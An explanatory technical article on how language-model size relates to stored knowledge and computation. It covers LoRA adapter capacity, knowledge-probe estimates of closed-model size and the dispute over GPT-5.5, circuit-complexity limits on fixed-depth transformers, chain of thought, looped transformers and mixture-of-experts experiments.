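Developers often adapt a language model without changing its existing parameters. The most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing matrix and trains only those two. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, the smallest such adapter trains 2,000 parameters instead of a million. People often share the adapter as a separate file, and the amount of information it can store limits how much private training data it could reveal.

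Tan and colleagues trained adapters on random strings and found that the adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. The amount stored depends on the parameters' position as well as their number. Of three adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one in the feed-forward parts stored 3.06 bits per parameter, the one in the attention parts 2.03, and the one spread over both 2.99. A method that trains only extra vectors placed before the input stored 0.19 bits per parameter at about the same parameter count.

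The frozen model can also limit how much an adapter stores. An adapter on a randomly initialised model stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's output scores were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter did. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that multiplied all the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than with a pretrained model.

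How much an adapter stores in practice also depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues planted secret two-digit numbers in the training data for an ordinary task. Training on the written answers stored 92% of the secret bits. Reinforcement learning stored none, because it only rewarded or penalised answers the model produced itself, and the model hardly ever produced the secrets by chance.

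### Estimating the size of closed models

If stored facts take up a roughly fixed number of bits, the facts a model can recall are evidence of its size. This would be useful for models whose developers do not publish a parameter count. The usual alternative is to estimate size from a model's price and speed, but this estimate is uncertain by a factor of two or more because it depends on the hardware and the developer's profit margin.

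*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, April 2026, since revised) uses 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The easiest are about facts such as the capital of Portugal, and the harder ones are about when little-known institutions opened or what obscure computer scientists work on. Li chose facts that a model cannot derive from other knowledge and so has to store. Li assigned the tiers using six reference models of increasing size. For example, a question is in the fourth tier if the fourth-smallest model answers it correctly and the third-smallest does not, and in the seventh if no model answers it correctly.

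The answers themselves take up almost no space. By Li's estimate, the founding year of an institution contains about 9 bits, so 1,400 such answers would fit into a few thousand parameters. The method works only if the questions are a fair sample of everything a model has stored, and it needs models of known size to relate the score to a parameter count. In the revised version, Li fitted a straight line to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

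accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

A model with ten times as many parameters answers about 16 percentage points more of the questions correctly. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). Estimating size from accuracy is much less precise, because a difference of eight points in accuracy changes the estimate by a factor of three. In the revised version, the 90% interval runs from about a third of the estimated size to about three times it.

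For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicts accuracy better than active parameter count, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41 in the revised version. This agrees with the biography experiments and suggests that DeepSeek-V4-Flash trails V4-Pro on tests of knowledge because it has fewer total parameters.

Li also found that newer models know no more of these facts than older models of the same size. In the revised version, accuracy at a fixed size changed by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The "densing law", which holds that models of a given size become rapidly more capable over time, would imply a gain of 1.3 points a month. Models of a fixed size did improve by about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning. Better training methods seem to have reduced the number of parameters needed for reasoning,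 but not for arbitrary facts.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's paper attracted attention because it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis and found two serious problems, which they reported in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

One was the scoring, which in the first version gave one point for a correct answer, none for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer, averaged within each tier. According to the paper, negative averages were left unchanged, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most, since they guess wrongly more often. Models with under a billion parameters scored about 0.05 with this floor and −0.39 without it, while models with over 500 billion scored 0.57 and 0.51. The floor therefore made scores rise more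 slowly with size, so a closed model that scored slightly higher than the largest open models appeared to be much bigger. A lead of ten points multiplied the estimated parameter count by 4.8 with the floor and by 2.3 without it.

The other problem was with the questions. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of them as ambiguous or wrong. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name that several researchers share.

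With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC took the change as evidence that the method is unreliable for closed models, and did not present the new figure as the model's true size. In every check they made, accuracy still rose with size, and they still found no improvement over time. They agreed that total parameters predict knowledge better than active parameters, but thought the difference in R² was partly an artefact of the narrow range of active counts among the models.

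Li accepted the criticism in a reply below the post and said that his AI agent and Claude Code had generated the paper, code and dataset in about four days. He wrote that "no single point estimate is honest" and listed the results of other scoring rules.

| Source of the estimate | Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | GPT-5.5, trillions of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 1 point | raised to zero | 9.7 |
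| Sturb and LawrenceC, both corrections | 1 point | kept | about 1.5 |
| Li's reply | 1 point | kept | 1.9 |
| Li's reply | half a point | kept | 3.1 |
| Li's reply | half a point | raised to zero | 8.3 |
| Li's reply | none | none occur | 7.6 |
| Li, revised version | none | none occur | 4.7 (1.5 to 15.1) |

A good fit to the open models does not show which rule is right. Li chose the original rule because it had a high R², but Sturb and LawrenceC found that a penalty of a quarter of a point fitted the open models even better and gave much lower size estimates for the closed ones. The rules agree fairly well on models of known size but diverge beyond them, where their estimates can't be checked.

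The revised version drops the penalty, removes 89 ambiguous questions and reports ranges. Its range for GPT-5.5 includes the first version's estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters and, at its lower end, the critique's 1.5 trillion. Li notes that even this range may be too narrow, because very few of the open models have a trillion parameters or more. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, was not included.

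Accuracy also depends on how readily a model answers. Li's revised estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, about a quarter of the figure for the earlier Opus 4.5. Li attributes the difference to the newer model's more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds. A chain of thought can instead raise the estimate. It increased DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy by 17 points, which by the formula corresponds to twelve times as many parameters, although the model's parameters were unchanged. The extra text helped the model retrieve facts it had already stored.

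Another disadvantage of obscure facts is that they may be in one developer's training data but not in another's. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) uses texts that every developer's data is likely to contain many times, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Nikolić gives a model fragments of different lengths, records how often it predicts the next word correctly, and combines the results into a single index of size. On 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token, the estimates had an R² of 0.95. For closed models, Nikolić reports only lower bounds. Lower bounds calculated the same way were correct for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, but they don't show how much larger a closed model might be.

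## Why depth and step-by-step computation matter apart from size

A network can hold all the information a task needs and still be unable to finish the task in one forward pass. The number of operations it can perform one after another depends mainly on its depth, while its storage capacity depends mainly on its total number of parameters. A developer can multiply the parameter count by a thousand without adding a layer. Circuit complexity, a branch of computer science that studies how far a computation can run in parallel, helps determine which problems a network of fixed depth can solve.

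### Circuits and the class TC⁰

A circuit is a set of connected gates, each of which takes some bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses a single bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that do not depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth determines how long the computation takes on unlimited parallel hardware.

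A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a problem whose inputs vary in length needs a separate circuit for each length n. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with the same depth for all n and a size that grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or n⁵. A simple program must also be able to generate the circuits. Otherwise, they could contain answers that no program can compute, as the transformer with Chaitin's constant does.

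Many useful problems are in TC⁰, including sorting a list and adding or multiplying two long numbers.

### Why a forward pass stays inside TC⁰

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that TC⁰ circuits can reproduce everything a transformer does in one forward pass. They assume that the number of layers does not depend on n, the number of input tokens, and that the values at each position take at most c × log₂ n bits, where c is a constant. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, which is enough bits to identify any position in the text but not to store the whole text at one position.

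A string of c × log₂ n bits has n^c possible values, so a circuit can compute any function of it with a lookup table. NOT gates invert the input bits, a separate AND gate detects each possible value, and OR gates combine the results into the output. The table has a depth of 3 and polynomial size. Scoring a query against a key, multiplying a value by its weight and applying the feed-forward part are all functions of strings this short.

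Attention also adds up contributions from all n positions, which together are too long for a lookup table. However, circuits with majority gates can add n short numbers at a fixed depth, s. Each layer needs two of these sums, one to normalise the weights and one to combine the values, as well as three tables. The embedding needs another table, so a transformer with L layers corresponds to a circuit with

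depth = 3 + (9 + 2s) × L

This formula does not include the length of the text, so a longer text needs a larger circuit but not a deeper one. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the fact that hardware can process all positions in a transformer in parallel, which also makes transformers efficient to train. They suggest that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

Making the network wider does not avoid the limit. A wider layer needs more multiplications, which a circuit can do in parallel, and longer sums, which a circuit can still compute in a fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows as a polynomial in the input length n. The same is true of adding filler tokens, which lengthen the input without adding information. The width would have to grow faster than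 every polynomial for the transformer to leave TC⁰, and even polynomial growth quickly becomes impractical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a width of n³ would mean a billion numbers per token. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model also work in parallel, so adding experts can add a trillion parameters without adding depth.

The limit is close to exact, because Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC⁰ if their width can grow polynomially.

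### Tracking five objects

Suppose five objects, A to E, start in positions 1 to 5, and a text lists n swaps, each between two positions. The task is to give the final order of the objects. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns ABCDE into BCADE, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. The result therefore depends on the order of the swaps, not just on how often each one occurs.

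The task needs very little storage. Five objects have 120 possible orders and there are ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries gives the result of every swap. But the obvious method uses the table n times in sequence. Each new order depends on the previous one, and a transformer layer can use only results from the layers below it. The current order therefore moves up at least one layer with every swap, an effect Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) describe in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. A 96-layer network runs out of layers after at most 96 swaps.

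A better method could combine the swaps in parallel. Whether any method can do so at a fixed depth for all n depends on an unsolved problem about NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. NC¹ contains TC⁰. Tracking five objects is NC¹-complete, which means that very simple circuits can translate every other problem in NC¹ into it. If fixed-depth circuits with majority gates could track five objects, TC⁰ and NC¹ would therefore be the same class. Most theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it, so the claim that no fixed-depth transformer can do this task for all n is also unproved.

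*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that fixed-depth circuits can track up to four objects, but tracking any fixed number from five upwards is NC¹-complete. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves the same result for videos in which identical objects change places, using only swaps of neighbours. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves it for tracking a chessboard from a list of moves, by encoding rearrangements of five objects as sequences of chess moves.

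### How extra depth helps

A network can combine swaps without first working out the order of the objects, because two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to one. With eight swaps, it can combine neighbouring pairs into four rearrangements, then combine those into two, and then into one. This takes three rounds instead of eight steps, and a million swaps take 20 rounds.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal turn this method into a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. The construction works for every regular language, meaning any problem that a program with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading the input once. They also give a looped version, which runs the same eight layers in every round and then runs nine final layers once. For a million swaps, it applies 169 layers but has the parameters of 17. The same parameters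 work for any input length, as long as the number of rounds can increase.

Another way to avoid the limit is to let a layer pass information from one token to the next. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the language model Olmo 3 with recurrent layers, which update a stored state at every token. The hybrid is only slightly larger than the original, with 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion, but hybrids of this type can express state-tracking tasks that fixed-depth transformers cannot, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The hybrid also reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer training tokens. MMLU does not test state tracking, so this result alone does not show that the extra expressive power caused the improvement.

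### How written steps help

A transformer can also track the five objects by writing down their order after every swap. Each forward pass then has to apply only one swap to the last order written, so the number of layers can stay the same for any number of swaps. Which problems a fixed-depth transformer can solve therefore depends on how many tokens it may write before it answers.

| Tokens written, for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute |
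|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, including the five-object task, and some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything that any program can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove the results for linear and polynomial numbers of tokens by showing that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a long tape by following fixed rules. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, and each token records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved.

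The transformer does not store the tape. To read the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up all the recorded moves, finds the last step at which the machine was in the same place, and retrieves the symbol written there. Attention can do this with a fixed number of layers, so a computation of t steps takes about t tokens. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that T written tokens are enough to simulate a circuit with T gates.

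Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program included in their input. A transformer with fixed parameters that simulates one can therefore carry out any computation, if the prompt contains the program and there is no limit on how much the transformer can write. More parameters may let it store more programs or finish in fewer steps, but they do not extend what it can compute in principle.

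These proofs assume somewhat idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal use attention that divides its weight equally among the positions with the highest score, and numerical precision that grows slowly with the amount of text. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) compares the known constructions. Brösamle and Eckstein found only one that uses ordinary softmax attention and a completely fixed set of parameters, and it needs exponentially many tokens. Their own construction uses softmax and needs only about t tokens, but its parameter count grows roughly as (log t)³. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for it up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

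Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out a systematic search. The models failed when the text became too long, and larger models could handle longer texts. Increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits had almost no effect. This fits their construction, in which the model has to grow with the length of the text.

### Limits that need no unproved assumption

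Some limits do not depend on whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Suppose a prompt says that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771. Finding the father's birthday takes two lookups, and the second needs the name that the first one returns. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove that a single attention layer cannot always do this when the two lists of facts are long. If each list has n entries, the layer must fail on some inputs when

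H × (d + 1) × p < n × log₂ n

Here H is the number of attention heads, d is the number of values each head outputs, and p is the number of bits per value. The right-hand side is the information in the second list, which pairs each of n names with one of n possible answers. The left-hand side is how much of this information can reach the question. A head outputs a weighted average, so the second list contributes only d sums and one total weight to each head. Because the layer reads both lists at once, these numbers must cover every name the first lookup might return. If they have too few bits, two different lists produce the same numbers, and the layer gives a wrong answer for at least one of them.

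A layer with a width of 16,384 and 128 heads has 128 values per head. At 16 bits per value, the left-hand side is about 264,000 bits, and the limit begins at around 18,600 entries per list. Peng and colleagues also call d the embedding dimension. If d were the full width, the limit would begin near 1.6 million entries, but their proof depends only on the output size of each head.

Two lists of 18,600 short facts fit into a context of a million tokens, so real prompts can be long enough for this limit to apply to a single layer. The guaranteed error rate, averaged over random lists and questions, starts near zero and reaches about 19% at 40,000 entries. But language models have dozens of layers, and two are enough to solve the problem, because the first can find the father's name and the second can find his birthday.

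Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the argument to L layers and a chain of L dependent lookups. The lists come in the reverse of the order in which the model needs them. Since each position can draw only on earlier text, the positions that contain a list cannot use the results of lookups in later lists. An L-layer transformer cannot solve this task if

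H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. For the layer with 128 heads, the left-hand side is 2¹⁸. Even with L = 1, the prompt would need at least 2²⁸⁸ tokens, or about 5 × 10⁸⁶, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With two layers it would need 2⁴⁶⁰⁸. No practical model comes close to meeting this condition.

The theorem is important because it proves, without assuming anything about complexity classes, that depth or written steps can replace a very large amount of width. Chen and colleagues show that an L-layer transformer needs a number of parameters polynomial in n to solve the task, while a transformer with one more layer can solve it with a number that grows only as a power of log n. A single-layer transformer can also solve it with few parameters if it writes L intermediate steps.

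### Whether the limits matter at realistic lengths

The TC⁰ argument concerns inputs of unlimited length, but every real model has a maximum input length. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer may solve these problems easily when the input length n is small. In practice, the important limit is how long an input a given number of layers can handle.

Merrill and Sabharwal's later work gives an answer for regular languages, including the five-object task. By their formula, L layers are enough for at least 2^((L−9)/4) swaps if each swap is one token. This is about 54 swaps for 32 layers, 220,000 for 80, and 2.1 million for 93, the depth of Kimi K3. The paper's introduction gives figures twice as high for 32 and 80 layers because it leaves out the rounding in the number of layers. Large models therefore have enough layers to represent this task for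 the longest texts they accept, although the proof again assumes idealised attention.

For other problems, input length is a tighter limit than depth. Merrill and Sabharwal also consider whether a path connects two points in a graph. By their formula, 80 layers are enough for about a billion points. But the construction needs n³ filler tokens for n points, so a graph of 100 points needs a million filler tokens.

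They also trained transformers on a version of the five-object task that uses only the 60 rearrangements made of an even number of swaps. This version is also NC¹-complete. For each network, they measured the longest sequence it could track with at least 95% accuracy. According to the curves they fitted, a network with 6 layers and a width of 512 can track about 23 rearrangements. Doubling the width raises this to about 30, while increasing the depth to 24 layers raises it to about 310. Both changes quadruple the parameters in the layers. Depth was therefore much more useful than width on this task, as the theory predicts.

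### The serial depth of real models

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) estimate how many operations real models can perform in sequence during one forward pass. They break each network into operations on at most two numbers and count the operations in the longest chain. Adding four numbers takes two steps, for example, because two pairs can be added at the same time. The counts are upper bounds, since a different circuit might compute the same output in fewer steps.

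They calculated the bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand and with a program, and the program gave somewhat higher figures. They also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts design.

| Model | Serial depth, by hand | Serial depth, by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |
| Mixture-of-experts design, 91 billion parameters | not calculated | 4,096 |

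The largest Gemma model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the serial depth. The mixture-of-experts design has more parameters than any of the Gemma models but the lowest serial depth. Nearly all of its parameters are in the experts, which add little to the depth. The Gemma figures are for the maximum input length and the mixture-of-experts figure is for 512 tokens, but this makes little difference, since doubling the input adds only 20 steps to the 27B model.

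Writing tokens adds far more steps. If the 27B model writes 1,000 tokens before it answers, the longest possible chain of operations is about 1,000 times as long, or nearly 12 million steps. These figures do not show that a particular task needs written reasoning, because several thousand steps in a single pass are enough for substantial computation.

### Which tasks succeed without a chain of thought

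He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested this by removing the chain of thought. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that fixed-depth circuits of polynomial size can reach. For long sequences of the 60 even rearrangements, the ceiling is 1/60, the same as guessing. This result also assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, because otherwise such circuits could solve the task perfectly.

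Small four-layer transformers tracked sequences of up to 128 rearrangements perfectly when they wrote down every intermediate result. When He and colleagues replaced these results with filler, accuracy fell to about 1/60. Networks trained without these intermediate results could follow only the beginning of a long sequence: up to about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

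Networks trained to write at most every second result did no better than guessing. A four-layer network can follow 30 rearrangements without writing anything, so the depth limit cannot explain this failure. Training failed to find a solution, even though the network could represent one.

He and colleagues also described the task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest got 62% of the four-step problems right with a chain of thought, and no model got more than 3% right without one. But the models did equally badly without a chain of thought on two similar tasks that fixed-depth circuits can solve. These models should also be deep enough to handle far more than four steps, so the results are better evidence of what the models had learned than of the limits of a forward pass.

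On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters fell by 52 to 60 percentage points when filler replaced their chain of thought. They still solved 13% to 33% of the problems in a single pass, and larger models solved more, but the share that depended on the chain stayed roughly constant. It is unknown how many of the problems a model of a given depth could solve without a chain of thought, so a model with the same depth and different parameters might solve some of the remaining ones.

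## Experiments that separate parameter count from amount of computation

An ordinary transformer uses each parameter in its layers once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore performs about 2N operations per token, plus the comparisons between positions in attention, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the computation. When a larger model of this kind does better, the improvement could come from the extra storage or the extra computation.

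Two designs pull these apart. Looped transformers add computation without adding parameters, and mixture-of-experts models add parameters with little extra computation per token.

### Loops on small reasoning tasks

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) compares a model that runs k layers L times with two ordinary models. One has k layers, so it has the same number of parameters. The other has kL separate layers, so it does the same amount of computation with L times the parameters.

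In one task, the models had to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. On 32 numbers, an ordinary 12-layer model got every sum right. A single layer run 12 times got 99.6% right with a twelfth of the parameters, while a single layer run once got none right.

Another task used strings of 256 letters from a four-letter alphabet. Starting from the last letter, the model had to find the previous place where that letter occurs, move to the letter after it, and repeat this 32 times. Six separate layers reached 99.6% accuracy, one layer run six times reached 99.5%, and one layer run once reached 49.0%. The pattern was the same on chains of arithmetic modulo 7, where eight separate layers and one layer run eight times both scored 73.2%.

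All three tasks apply a simple rule many times. One layer has enough parameters for the rule, and the loop supplies the repetitions.

### Loops in language models

Predicting ordinary text also requires a large store of facts and vocabulary. Saunshi and colleagues trained language models on 250 billion tokens. Their baseline was an ordinary 24-layer model with a billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

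| Layers | Times run | Perplexity | Facts from memory | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 | 2 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The simple reasoning tasks are puzzles such as "if a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b, what is d?" Both looped models in the table solved more of these than the 24-layer model, although they predicted text less well and recalled fewer facts. On word problems, the 12-layer looped model beat the 24-layer model, but the 4-layer looped model did not.

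Saunshi and colleagues also trained ordinary 24-layer models with a penalty for differences between successive blocks of four layers, which changes neither the number of parameters nor the amount of computation. With a strong penalty, perplexity barely changed, but accuracy rose from 29.3% to 36.4% on word problems and from 47.5% to 57.2% on simple reasoning. Part of the advantage of loops therefore seems to come from the kind of solution that repeated layers encourage. However, a penalty a tenth as strong lowered the simple reasoning score to 42.5%.

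### What a loop is worth

Running a layer again costs as much computation as running a new one, so developers need to know how much of the benefit of a new layer they get. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimated this from 116 training runs. All their models applied 20 layers per token, but in some of them a smaller block of middle layers ran two, four or eight times. The number of parameters that an ordinary model would need to predict text equally well, after training on the same number of tokens, was about

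equivalent parameters = parameters outside the loop + r^0.46 × parameters inside the loop

where r is the number of times the loop runs. An exponent of 1 would make a repeated layer as good as a new one, and an exponent of 0 would make the repetition useless. At 0.46, running a block four times makes its parameters worth 1.9 times their number. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

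The exponent depends on the design. It rose to 0.65 when two parallel streams of values carried information between loops, and fell to 0.38 with a common shortcut that trains only the later passes through the loop. In *Tying the Loop*, Jaggi (2026) cites a more favourable result for Parcae, a looped model with 770 million parameters that matched an ordinary one with 1.3 billion. That comparison also holds the data constant but not the computation.

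Schwethelm and colleagues did not confirm the advantage in reasoning. On word problems and simple reasoning tasks, looped and ordinary models differed no more than repeated runs did. Their largest runs used 47 billion tokens, compared with 250 billion for Saunshi and colleagues, so the models may have been too weak at reasoning for a difference to show.

Looped models can predict text at least as well as standard transformers that apply the same number of layers. In an ordinary loop, each pass adds its results to the same vector with equal weight. In *Loopback Transformer*, Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead store what each block adds and let the model learn how much of each addition to use, with less weight on earlier passes by default. They compared this design with standard transformers of 191 million to 3 billion parameters, using the same training tokens and the same number of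 layers applied. The looped models predicted text better at all five sizes, with 40% to 75% as many parameters in their layers, though at the smallest size the gap was tiny, a loss of 2.619 against 2.624. The standard transformers kept ordinary connections between layers, so some of the gain may come from the new connections rather than from looping.

### Ouro

Ouro is a pair of looped language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports that the models were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and run all their layers four times, which gives the smaller model 96 layers of computation and the larger one 192. On several tests they matched ordinary models about three times their size. The table compares them with two models from Alibaba.

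| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |
| MMLU (broad multiple choice) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

The Ouro models save storage but not computation. With four loops, the smaller model does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 5 billion parameters. The training data also differed. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens. The later stages of Ouro's training concentrated on mathematics and code, which may explain part of Ouro's lead on MATH-500.

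Controlled experiments on much smaller models give clearer evidence. The Ouro team trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times.

Looping, or running the same layers several times, did help the models combine what they had stored. In one task, models evaluated nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23, with up to 24 operations, without writing any steps. Three layers run four times got 92.2% of the longest expressions right. Three layers run once got 11.0%, and twelve separate layers, which do as much computation as the looped model, got 34.8%. In another task, the models learned facts about invented people and then answered questions that chained three of them, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of this person's colleague?" Looped models learned to do this from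 fewer example questions than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters.

One explanation is the order of the layers. If an ordinary network stores a fact only in its tenth layer, it cannot look up that fact in response to something it works out in the fifteenth. A looped network runs the tenth layer again on the next pass, so it can. The Ouro paper also suggests that sharing parameters leaves fewer possible functions for training to choose from, which would reduce the number of examples the network needs.

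### A larger function class that training does not use

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of advantage on a task in which every intermediate step is known. The prompt lists, in random order, 16 arrows that link 16 points into a ring. The model is given a starting point and a number of arrows to follow, up to 15, and must report the point it reaches.

One experiment compared a looped model that runs four layers eight times with an ordinary model of 32 separate layers. The looped model has 3.2 million parameters and the ordinary one 25.7 million. At a learning rate of 0.001, the looped model learned the task in all five training runs and the ordinary model in none, although the ordinary model succeeded in two of five when training also scored the predictions of some intermediate layers. At 0.0003, the looped model succeeded in five runs and the ordinary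 model in four. At 0.0001, each succeeded once.

For practical purposes, the ordinary model has a larger function class than the looped model. Copying the looped model's four layers eight times would give a 32-layer network that does almost the same computation, missing only a small learned vector that the looped model adds before each pass. The successful runs at the lower learning rate also prove that 32 separate layers can represent a solution, so the failures at the higher rate were failures of training. The larger function class contains a solution if the smaller one does, but nothing in an ordinary network pushes training to use the same rule in every block of layers.

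The two models also solved the task differently. Sesodia and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect each point along the path in the models' internal values. In most runs of the looped model, the points appeared in order, at about one per pass. A model with only four passes fitted several steps into each pass. In the ordinary model, on four-step questions, the points appeared together in the last few layers. They also copied the looped model's internal values from one prompt into another with a different starting point. The model then finished the path from the first prompt, so it was using these values to find its answer.

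The looped model's advantage was less reliable on longer chains. With a ring of 32 points and a learning rate of 0.0003, the ordinary model didn't get past one step in any of three runs. The looped model managed six steps in one run, one step in another and none in the third.

### More experts with the same computation

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mixture of Parrots* that adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model improves memorisation more than reasoning. They trained models on invented phone books with five-letter names and eight-digit numbers, then found the largest book that each model could recall with at least 90% accuracy. Mixture-of-experts models did as well as ordinary models with the same total number of parameters, although they used only two experts per layer for each token. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed an ordinary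 model with ten times as many.

In a reasoning task, models had to find the shortest path between two points in graphs with 50 points. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model helped little, whereas making an ordinary transformer wider consistently helped.

A theorem about a simpler task may explain why. The task is to decide whether a path of exactly two edges connects two points, meaning they share a neighbour. In a one-layer model, attention condenses the whole list of edges into one vector before the router chooses an expert, so no expert can recover information the vector is too narrow to hold. An ordinary one-layer transformer can solve the task if its width equals the number of points. A mixture-of-experts model with K experts and the same total number of parameters is narrower by a factor of √K, and is too narrow once K exceeds roughly (log N)², where N is the length of the input.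 The proof does not extend to models with several layers.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained language models on about 65 billion tokens. Accuracy on factual questions rose with the total number of parameters, but on commonsense and mathematics tests, mixture-of-experts models did worse than ordinary models with the same total. They also had a larger gap in accuracy between mathematics problems from their training data and new ones, which suggests that they had memorised more of the training problems.

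Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of experiments in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 125 billion training tokens. Factual recall kept improving as the number of experts increased. Accuracy on school mathematics rose at first and then fell, even though the models kept getting better at predicting text. Accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for this amount of data. Neither reinforcement learning nor a majority vote over 128 answers removed the decline, and programming tests showed a similar pattern.

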